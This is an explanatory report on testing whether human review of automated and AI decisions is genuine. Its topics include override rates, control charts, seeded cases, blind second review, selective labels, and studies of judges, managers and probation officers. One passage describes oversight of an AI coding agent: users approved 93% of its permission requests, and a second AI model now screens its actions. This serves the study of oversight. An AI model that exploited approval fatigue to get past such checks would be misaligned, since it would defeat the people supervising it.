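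Reviewers also handle different numbers of cases. A funnel plot puts the number of cases on the horizontal axis and the override rate on the vertical axis, with control limits that narrow as the number of cases grows. With a baseline of 8%, the upper limit is about 16% for a reviewer with 100 cases, 13% for one with 250 and 12% for one with 500. A rate of 14% is therefore within the limits for the first reviewer but above the upper limit for the other two.

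The standard formula for the lower limit can fail when there are few cases. With 100 cases and a true override rate of 8%, it puts the limit just below zero, so a reviewer who overrode nothing would never trigger an alarm, even though the chance of no overrides is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The software should calculate such probabilities exactly instead of using the formula.

To estimate a reviewer's true rate, the lender can use shrinkage, which pulls each observed rate towards the team's average, and pulls harder when there are few cases:

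estimated rate = *w* × reviewer's rate + (1 − *w*) × team's rate

The weight *w* is the variance of true rates between reviewers, divided by that variance plus the variance due to chance. The lender can estimate the variance of true rates by subtracting the chance variance from the variance it observes between reviewers. If the true rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points, their variance is 4. For 250 cases the chance variance is 2.9, so *w* is 4/6.9, or 0.58, and an observed rate of 14% shrinks to 11.5%. For 50 cases the chance variance is 14.7, so *w* is 0.21 and the same 14% shrinks to 9.3%.

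Shrunk rates are useful for deciding whose files to read first, because they keep new and part-time staff from filling both ends of the list. But a new reviewer with a real problem will look close to average until they have handled more cases.

### False alarms when many series are watched

Banks typically track overrides by reason, sales channel, analyst and score band, according to the OCC. Each split adds charts, and each chart can produce false alarms. If the lender keeps separate high-side and low-side charts for 12 reviewers, it has 24 charts. With limits set at three standard errors, it has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm in a given month and slightly more than a 50% chance over a year. With limits at two standard errors, it would have at least one false alarm in about two months out of three.

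If further splits by product and branch bring the total to 200 series, the lender should expect six or seven false alarms a year even at three standard errors. Moving the limits to 3.5 standard errors would cut that to about one, but real changes would take longer to detect. The lender could keep the narrower limits for the few series where a missed change would do the most harm, such as the overall high-side and low-side rates, and use the wider ones elsewhere. It should make these choices in advance, because if an analyst looks through 200 charts and then reports the strangest one, the result is probably due to chance.

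### The 10% rule and other fixed thresholds

Many people in banking have heard that an override rate above 10% is too high. An early written source is a question-and-answer column in the newsletter Compliance Action (1999). A reader had heard that examiners would look for discrimination if a lender overrode more than 10% of its credit scores, and asked where this was written. The column replied that "the word on the street" was that examiners, at least at the OCC, used the figure, but that it was not in the examination procedures. It suggested that lenders audit their overrides at 5% or even less, but gave no data for either number.

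The official texts support the column's caution. The passages on overrides in the OCC's 1996 handbook, 1997 appendix and 2021 handbook, and in the FDIC's manual, contain no numerical limit. In 1996 the OCC told examiners to compare a bank's rate with the level described as reasonable in the scoring system's manual. In the 1997 appendix, it asked banks to set their own maximum. That appendix lapsed with the rest of the bulletin in April 2026, but the 2021 handbook is not on the OCC's list of withdrawn documents.

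The 2021 handbook contains a hypothetical table of decisions by credit score. Its headings are imprecise, but the cutoff is presumably 650, because most applicants at or above that score get credit and most below it don't. With that cutoff, the bank declines 110 of 1,160 applicants at or above it (9.5%) and approves 72 of 572 below it (12.6%), for an overall override rate of 10.5%. The OCC did not offer these numbers as a standard, but it probably wouldn't have chosen them as an example if it treated 10% as a limit.

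Some banks set fixed override limits. A contributor to *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose*, a thread on a bankers' forum, describes a bank that moved from loan officers' judgement to automated underwriting. For a six-month trial, it allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides. It then compared the loans with its expectations and cut the limits to 10% and 5%. This is one anecdote, but the bank at least based its final limits on its own results.

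A fixed threshold has two technical faults. First, people repeat the number without the denominator. The invented lender exceeds 5% on all three of its rates per review and on none of its rates per recommendation. Second, it ignores the number of cases. For the lender as a whole, 10% is four standard errors above the baseline, so a real problem could continue for a long time without reaching it. For a reviewer with 250 cases a month and a true rate of 8%, chance alone will push the rate above 10% about one month in ten, so on average one of the 12 reviewers would exceed the threshold each month.

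A reasonable rate also depends on the product, the model's purpose and how far the bank has moved from human judgement to automation, according to the OCC's 1997 appendix. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of its manual, the FDIC accepted a temporary rise while staff gain confidence in a new system, but warned that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* suggests that frequent overrides point to a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies. A lender that sends only its hardest cases to reviewers should expect a higher rate per review than one that sends every case.

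These are good reasons to judge the rate against the lender's own baseline, with limits that account for the number of cases. The lender should set those limits, and decide what it will do when a rate crosses them, before it sees the results. The OCC calls this prudent in its advice on tracking scoring models, and adds that valid statistical tests often work better than judging charts by eye.

However, a baseline describes what is normal at the lender, which may not be good. If the reviewers were already approving files unread during the 12 months that produced the 8%, a control chart will raise no alarm while they continue to do so. The FDIC lists both high and extremely low exception volumes as warning signs, but the reason it gives for low volumes is that the lending policy may be too vague to break. Before relying on its baseline, the lender needs separate evidence that reviewers actually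 examined the files.

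## Testing whether human review is real

If the lender's override rate stays at 8%, its reviewers disagree with the system about as often as before, but possibly in the wrong cases. The rate depends on three quantities: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of those that reviewers catch (*s*, the catch rate), and the share of right recommendations that they change (*f*, the false override rate).

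override rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

As in the samples of unreviewed decisions, a recommendation is wrong if it breaches the written lending policy.

### One override rate, two kinds of review

For the 3,000 recommendations that people review each month, two quite different situations both produce 240 overrides.

| | Weaker system, better reviewers | Stronger system, worse reviewers |
|---|---|---|
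| Wrong recommendations | 300 (*e* = 10%) | 120 (*e* = 4%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 180 (*s* = 60%) | 60 (*s* = 50%) |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 120 | 60 |
| Right recommendations wrongly changed | 60 (*f* = 2.2%) | 180 (*f* = 6.25%) |
| Overrides | 240 (8%) | 240 (8%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 180 | 240 |

In the first situation, review cuts wrong decisions from 300 to 180. In the second, it doubles them from 120 to 240, because reviewers overturn three correct recommendations for every wrong one they fix.

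A reviewer could also reach an 8% override rate by reversing every twelfth or thirteenth decision without opening the file. Both *s* and *f* would then be about 8%, however good or bad the system was. Overrides are related to errors only if *s* is clearly higher than *f*. Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between error detection, in which people spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them, and synergy, in which they also leave good outputs alone. Error detection requires a high *s*, and synergy also requires a low *f*.

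The override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can be catching. That share, *s*, can be at most the override rate divided by *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. With an override rate of 1%, reviewers could be catching every error if 1% of recommendations were wrong, but at most one in ten if 10% were wrong. A lender therefore needs a separate estimate of how often the system errs to judge whether a low override rate is alarming.

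### Very low override rates and very fast reviews

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported that staff disagreed with the tool in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Officials told the New York Times in 2024 that officers accept its risk score about 95% of the time.

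Both figures have an innocent explanation. The tool calculates its score from answers that staff supply, so an officer who believes a woman is in danger may have given answers that reflect that belief. An officer who then agrees with the score is partly agreeing with their own judgment. This makes the figures weaker evidence of automation bias, but it also means the officer's approval adds little as a second check.

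The evidence of a problem is stronger in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. Some of that agreement may have been reasonable, because with only three broad categories, a small error in someone's score often wouldn't change their category. But according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and where overrides were banned, a low override rate doesn't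 show whether advisers agreed with the algorithm.

The best-known case of fast review concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that it used the process for common, inexpensive tests, after patients had received them. Checking a test against a diagnosis may need no medical judgement, but if so, the doctor's signature adds nothing and it would be more accurate to count the denials as automated.

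The same question applies to AI agents, which produce many more decisions to review. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, such as running a test or editing a file the user has asked it to change. If 2% were harmful, the 7% that users rejected could include all of the harmful requests or none. Anthropic was worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and introduced a mode in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions.

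### When doctors override most warnings

Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. A doctor overrides a warning by prescribing the drug anyway. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2020 and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. With ranges that wide, a pooled average would be of little use to any particular hospital.

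A 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues shows why the override rate is a poor guide. Doctors treating outpatients overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and experts judged 53% of the overrides they examined appropriate. The doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney-related recommendations at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

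An override chart would show nearly identical lines for the allergy warnings and the kidney recommendations. The hospital should probably remove many of the allergy warnings, since doctors are right to ignore them and each one takes some attention. It should find out why doctors ignore the kidney recommendations, which are usually worth following.

### Experiments on automation bias

An experiment can measure automation bias better than everyday records can, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group saw advice without deliberate errors, and the other saw advice with errors planted in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the errors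 had no effect on the other three cases, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on the cases with bad advice. The trial was small, and few deployed systems are wrong half the time, but the second group did worse even though the doctors were trained and could have ignored the advice.

Experience doesn't prevent reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. EDPS cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

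A plausible explanation may persuade a reviewer to stop looking for errors, although many organisations hope explanations will help reviewers spot them. In a 2021 experiment, also cited by EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation.

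The design of the task also matters. In 2025, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. The lender could create the same problem if reviewers can agree with one click but must fill in a form and write a paragraph of explanation to override. Asking for one short reason in either case would remove most of the difference in effort.

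The experiment closest to lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. According to EDPS, 1,400 professionals made hiring or credit decisions, some without AI and others with recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. So a reviewer may examine a file carefully and still leave a biased recommendation in place because it appears to suit the employer.

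Bad results can therefore have causes other than inattention. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the case, the freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. Training reviewers to concentrate won't help if the lender's software hides the payslips or a manager complains about every override.

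### Seeded cases

The lender can measure its own catch rate with seeded cases, which are test applications with a recommendation it knows is wrong. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that the threat was artificial, and the airport has a record of whether they caught it.

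Suppose the lender adds 50 seeded cases to the month's 3,000 reviews, and reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 60%. For a small sample, the Wilson formula gives a more reliable 95% range than the simpler approximation used earlier:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the range is about 46% to 72%, which rules out both near-perfect review and pure rubber-stamping. The sample is too small to compare reviewers, who would get about four seeded cases each. A reviewer who catches two of four could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 85%. After a year each reviewer would have had 50 cases, enough for the lender to start making rough comparisons.

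A reviewer could score 100% on cases seeded with wrong recommendations by overriding everything, so the lender should also seed cases with correct recommendations and measure how often reviewers override them (the false override rate). Using both kinds also means that reviewers who learn to recognise a test case still won't know whether to override it.

#### Choosing the errors

The 60% applies to the errors the lender chose to plant. Suppose 25 of the 50 seeded cases contained a typing error in the applicant's income and 25 involved a temporary contract that was about to end. Reviewers caught 22 of the first kind and eight of the second. If real errors are 20% typing errors and 80% contract problems, the catch rate for real errors is nearer to

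0.20 × 22/25 + 0.80 × 8/25 = 43%

Mistakes found in earlier blind reviews are a good source of seeded cases because the system actually made them. But they leave out the mistakes nobody has found, which are probably harder to catch.

#### Protecting applicants and staff

A seeded case must not harm anyone. The lender should build it from a closed application, with the name and other identifying details changed, instead of giving a live applicant a false recommendation. The software must stop the case before it leads to a payment, a letter or a query to a credit bureau. Each seeded case also needs a mark visible to analysts but not to reviewers. If someone forgot to exclude the 50 seeded cases with wrong recommendations from the month's figures, the override rate would appear to be 270/3,050, or 8.9%.

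The lender should tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, but not when. Secret testing is likely to damage trust once reviewers discover it, and in some countries the lender may have to consult staff representatives first. Early results are better used to improve the process than to discipline individuals, because with only four cases each, differences between reviewers would be largely due to chance.

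#### How reviewers adapt

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. A made-up surname, an address that doesn't exist or a regular Monday morning arrival will reveal that a file is a test, and one reviewer may warn the others. The catch rate would then rise with no improvement in ordinary work. The lender can make this less likely by varying the timing and using each case only once.

Seeded errors can change reviewers' behaviour even when they are perfectly disguised. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for objects in images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding many seeded errors makes errors less rare, so it can make reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be. This helps while the seeding lasts, but the measured catch rate will then overstate how well reviewers did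 before. At the lender, 50 seeded errors among some 3,000 cases would raise the number of errors by about a sixth if 10% of ordinary recommendations were already wrong, but would more than quadruple it if only 0.5% were.

### Blind second review

The lender already uses blind second review on decisions that nobody reviewed. It can also use this method on reviewed cases to estimate *e*, *s* and *f* without inserting artificial errors.

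Suppose second reviewers examine all 240 overrides and a random 300 of the 2,760 cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the system. They find that 180 of the overrides corrected an error and 60 introduced one. Among the 300 agreements, they find 13 wrong decisions, or 4.3%, which suggests about 120 missed errors among all 2,760. The estimates follow:

- *e* = (180 + 120)/3,000 = 10%
- *s* = 180/(180 + 120) = 60%
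- *f* = 60/2,700 = 2.2%

These match the first column of the earlier table, so this lender has a weaker system and better reviewers. The number of missed errors is the least certain estimate. The Wilson interval for 13 out of 300 is about 2.5% to 7.3%, or 70 to 200 missed errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 47% to 72%.

That is almost the same range as the 50 seeded cases gave, but it requires re-examining 540 files, which is more than a month's work for two reviewers. The advantage is that the result describes errors the system really makes. A lender could reasonably run seeded cases every month and a blind review once or twice a year. If the two results differ widely, the seeded cases are probably too easy, too hard or too recognisable.

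Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly objected to 3% of sound decisions, they would report about nine false errors among the 300 agreements, compared with 13 real ones. A third person should settle each disagreement without knowing which decision came first.

#### Asking for a judgement before showing the recommendation

A small change to the review screen can show how strongly the recommendation influences reviewers. For a random half of the 3,000 cases, the software asks the reviewer for a provisional decision before showing the recommendation. For the other half, it shows the recommendation from the start.

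Suppose the provisional decisions differ from the recommendation in 180 of 1,500 cases (12%), while reviewers who see it from the start override it in 120 of 1,500 (8%). The gap of four percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the recommendation from the start has removed about a third of the disagreement.

Some of that influence may be useful, because a recommendation to decline can make a reviewer notice a debt she had overlooked. To check whether it helped, the lender can order a blind second review of the cases in which reviewers changed their provisional decision to match the system.

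The car-loan applicant's record shows that reviewer R07 had her file open for three and a half minutes before the recommendation appeared. R07 therefore had an opportunity to form an independent view, but a provisional decision logged in those minutes would be much better evidence that R07 formed one.

### Review time

R07 spent six minutes and 50 seconds on that application. At that pace, 250 cases a month would take about 28 hours, which is feasible. If the lender doubled the caseload and gave reviewers other duties, it could calculate, without testing anyone, that they no longer had time to read the files.

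The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. EDPS notes that someone can check whether an image shows a person driving faster than they can judge whether it shows a traffic offence. The lender could time several experienced reviewers as they read complete files and set a minimum for each loan type. Suppose it takes at least 40 seconds to open the four required documents, but 400 of the month's 3,000 reviews took less. In those 400 cases, the reviewer cannot have done the review the policy describes.

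A review time above the minimum proves much less. A reviewer may leave a file open while answering the phone, and staff who know the lender watches for short reviews will learn to wait before clicking. An experienced reviewer may also handle a simple case quickly and correctly. Once the lender has a few hundred seeded cases, it can check whether speed matters by comparing catch rates in fast and slow reviews.

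Management targets can push reviewers to rush. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, officials were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A lender that pays reviewers by the number of files they close should expect a similar result.

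### Whether overrides fall as confidence rises

If the system's confidence scores are at all informative, a low-confidence recommendation is more likely to be wrong than a high-confidence one. Attentive reviewers should therefore override it more often.

| Confidence score | Reviewed cases | Overrides if they fall with confidence | Overrides if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 140 (14.0%) | 80 (8.0%) |
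| 0.80 to 0.94 | 1,200 | 80 (6.7%) | 96 (8.0%) |
| 0.95 and above | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 64 (8.0%) |
| All | 3,000 | 240 (8.0%) | 240 (8.0%) |

Random overriding would produce the flat pattern in the last column. Excellent reviewers could also produce it if they were working with confidence scores that don't predict errors, since errors would then be equally common in every band. The lender should check how well the scores separate right recommendations from wrong ones before it blames the staff.

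An override rate that falls as the model's confidence rises is also ambiguous if reviewers can see the confidence score. They may find fewer errors among confident recommendations because there are fewer, or because they check less carefully when they see a score of 0.97. The EDPS recommends giving operators confidence scores to help them judge an output's reliability, but badly calibrated scores could make automation bias worse.

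Seeded cases can separate the two explanations. The software could show a random 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations with a score of 0.70 and the other 25 with 0.97. If reviewers catch 20 of the first group and 10 of the second, the higher score has cut their catch rate from 80% to 40%, although the errors were equally easy to find. The lender might then hide the score until the reviewer has made a provisional decision.

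If reviewers catch hardly any seeded errors at any score, the lender has little reason to call its process human review. EDPS recommends that deployers presume a system is making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its suggestions. The lender's automation-only share would then be close to 100% instead of 70%.

### Colorado's evidence rules and overriding for show

Whether human review is real or nominal will soon have legal consequences in Colorado. The state's new rules presume that a recommendation influenced a decision once the decision-maker has seen it. According to Staney, the deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence about how the person decided.

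| Evidence that counts | What the lender could produce | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis of substantial other information | A provisional decision made before the recommendation appeared, with a note on the payslips | Reviewers can paste in standard notes |
| The time reasonably necessary | Active review times and caseloads | An open file may be an unread one |
| Authority to conduct an independent review | Written powers, and overrides that needed no manager's approval | Managers may discourage overrides informally |
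| Expertise in the subject | Training records and catch rates | Trained people still follow bad advice |
| A decision inconsistent with the system's output | Logged overrides | A reviewer can override without reading the file |

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, though the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut it.

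Before the state arrived at this text, the Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two different standards for comment. Both presumed influence only if the final decision was consistent with the output. The first accepted, as evidence against that presumption, a judgement recorded before the output was available or a decision that departed from it. The second depended instead on whether the person had analysed substantial other information and had the authority and understanding to act on it.

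By October the department had chosen the second standard but kept consistency as a trigger. Crenshaw objected that this "penalizes accuracy", because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the system. The objection has some force, since a perfect reviewer will agree 99% of the time with a system that is wrong 1% of the time. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the reviewer analyzed the case independently or deferred to the system, so it seems reasonable to ask for further evidence. The presumption also determines only whether the law's duties apply, not whether the deployer discriminated against anyone.

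Counting overrides as evidence of real human review creates an incentive to override for show. The wording Staney quotes, that the deployer "made a decision that was not consistent" with the output, may cover only the disputed case. The incentive would then be limited, because a reviewer would have to change the decision the lender wanted to defend. If overrides in earlier cases also count, a lender with few of them would gain by producing some.

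Suppose a reviewer who never reads the files reverses 20 of 250 recommendations at random to reach the team's usual 8%. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, about two of the 20 reversals will be corrections and 18 will be new errors that affect real applicants, yet the reviewer's override rate will look better than before. A blind second review would reveal the problem by showing that only about 10% of this reviewer's overrides were right, compared with 75% for the better reviewers in the earlier example. Overrides made only to raise the rate may also cluster in small loans, where mistakes cost the lender little, or in the last days before a report is due.

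The same incentive appears in the August draft's provisions on reviews that applicants request after a refusal. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) stated that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", but even a careless reversal would meet that description. The draft had better safeguards elsewhere. It barred upper management from steering reviewers and required deployers to protect reviewers from retaliation. For every approval, modification or override, it also required a record of the evidence available to the reviewer, the time of the review and a written justification. A reviewer who had good grounds to agree with the system could use that record to prove it without overriding the output.

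## Checking whether overrides improve decisions

In the blind second review, 180 of the lender's 240 overrides corrected a breach of the written lending policy. But the policy may be a poor guide to who repays. The lender therefore also needs to measure override performance, which compares how the overridden cases turned out with how they would have turned out under the system's recommendations.

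This is fairly easy for the 96 applicants a month whom reviewers approve against the recommendation. Following the system would have meant no loan, and so no profit or loss. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 from a borrower who repays and loses $5,000 on one who defaults. It breaks even when 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%, of borrowers default. If 12 of the 96 have defaulted after two years (12.5%), the overrides have earned

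84 × $1,000 − 12 × $5,000 = $24,000

One month's 96 loans are too few to show whether these overrides make money, because the 95% range for the default rate is about 7% to 21%. If the default rate stayed the same over a year, 1,152 loans would narrow the range to about 11% to 14.5%, which is below the break-even rate.

### The selective labels problem

The 144 applicants whom reviewers declined against the recommendation never got a loan, so the lender can't see whether they would have repaid. Declining them cost the lender $144,000 if all of them would have repaid, and saved it $720,000 if all would have defaulted. Including the $24,000 gained from the approvals, the month's overrides may have lost the lender as much as $120,000 or gained it as much as $744,000.

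The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the AI system would have declined, repayment data showed which of them was right, but when the officer declined someone the system would have approved, there were no repayment data. Mistaken declines therefore stayed hidden, and these mostly harm the applicant, whereas bad approvals mostly harm the lender.

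The problem also affects tests of the system itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants misstates the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

An analyst might estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that declined applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded data. This works only if reviewers had no relevant information beyond the records. The woman with six weeks left on her contract has the same recorded income and debts as some people in permanent jobs, but she is a riskier borrower. The assumption therefore fails in the cases where an override is most likely to be useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that without such an assumption, the data may support only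 a range of answers.

### Ways to estimate what would have happened

#### Loans just above the cutoff

If the system's recommendations depend on a credit score cutoff, the lender can compare the default rate of borrowers whom reviewers approved below the cutoff with that of borrowers approved just above it. If the rates are similar, such as 12.5% and 12%, reviewers are finding people below the cutoff who are about as safe as the riskiest customers the lender normally accepts.

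The comparison assumes that both groups had similar loans for the same length of time. If reviewers lent the first group half as much, or asked for a guarantor, the loan terms may explain the low default rate. The method also can't be used to assess the 144 declines.

#### Differences between reviewers

If the software assigns cases at random, strict and lenient reviewers see similar applicants. The lenient ones approve some people the strict ones would have declined, and the lender learns whether those people repay.

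Suppose 6.0% of borrowers default when a reviewer approves 90% of the system's recommended approvals, and 6.6% default when a reviewer approves 96%. Extending this trend in a straight line to 100% gives an estimated default rate of 7.0% if reviewers had declined nobody. That would be 140 defaults among 2,000 recommended approvals. The 1,856 people reviewers approved account for about 117 of those defaults, so the 144 they declined would have accounted for about 23, a default rate of 16%.

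These reviewers picked out riskier applicants, but the applicants' default rate was so close to break-even that declining them made little difference to the lender's profit. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line reached 6.8% or 7.2% instead of 7.0%, the default rate among the 144 would be 13.5% or 19%, which are on opposite sides of break-even. With only 12 reviewers, the lender would need many years of cases to estimate the line that precisely.

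The method requires random assignment and assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the observed approval rates. It also assumes that reviewers affect repayment only by approving or declining, not by changing the terms.

#### A small random share

The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants whom reviewers want to decline despite a recommendation to approve, or about 173 a year. If 28 of them (16%) defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate among all such applicants would be about 11% to 22%. The lender would roughly break even on the experiment at a 16% default rate, but would lose almost $350,000 if half the borrowers defaulted.

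This method assumes only that the selection is truly random and that staff treat the loans like any others. Default harms the borrower too, so the lender should leave out people who plainly can't afford the loan, but then the result won't apply to them. Courts could hardly use the method, because they would have to release a random tenth of the defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

#### Expert re-review

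Experts can read the 144 files and estimate who would have repaid. This assumes they can forecast repayment from a file, which is harder than spotting a policy breach. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgements for patients whose potential for recovery is unknown because of treatment decisions. It treats the judgements as imperfect guesses and evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes.

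The lender can test its experts by mixing in files of past borrowers without revealing who defaulted. If the experts can't identify the riskier borrowers, the lender has little reason to trust their opinions on the 144.

### Bail judges

The main field studies of override performance examine statistical scores simpler than most current AI systems. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares randomly assigned judges to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A risk tool used facts such as age and criminal record to recommend releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

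The law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers had a clear outcome to measure, but they couldn't observe it for defendants whom judges had detained. Under the best and worst possible assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%.

A judge may also override the tool simply because she prefers to release more people. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

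On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% did better than the tool.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a supervisor couldn't have identified the better judges by comparing override rates. They seem to have made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

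The evidence that most judges did worse than the tool is stronger than the explanation of why a few did better. About six of the 62 judges (10 per cent) did better, and the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence about these judges suggestive. The setting may also have put the judges at a disadvantage. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new about the defendant.

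### Hiring managers

Employers don't usually learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, partly got round this by looking at people whom managers first passed over and later hired. They studied 15 firms that used an online test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could ignore the ratings. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They judged each hire by how long the person stayed, since the median worker left after 99 days and training took weeks.

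Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Green and yellow applicants who were passed over for a red applicant but hired later stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicants. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Where firms recorded output per hour, exceptions brought no clear gain, so there is little sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers. A bigger weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes refused offers a less likely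 explanation.

### Probation officers

Selective labels are less of a problem in probation, because the authorities can record new arrests whatever risk level an officer has chosen. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A tool assigned each person to one of four risk levels, and officers could change the level with a supervisor's approval. They changed it for 10.6% of people, nearly always upwards.

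For the people whose level changed, the tool's original levels predicted arrest within two years with an AUROC of 0.67. The officers' levels had an AUROC of 0.56, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most of the drop came from a policy on sex offences, under which officers moved nearly everyone affected to the highest level. The AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for that group, but only from 0.67 to 0.63 for overrides based on an officer's own judgement. The most common reason for the latter was substance abuse, which was already included in the tool's calculation.

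The officers' levels could look worse than they were if closer supervision prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. That doesn't answer the objection, because the rate has to match when both sets cover the same people and the same arrests. The study also counted arrests for minor and serious offences alike, but an officer may have raised someone's level out of concern about a rare but very serious crime.

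Cohen and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, mostly from Canada, which generally found that overrides made predictions worse. In one study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the decline was too small to rule out chance.

### Child-welfare screeners

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better when a technical fault gave them wrong risk scores. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The fault replaced some of the data with zeros, so some scores were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones across 11,802 reports.

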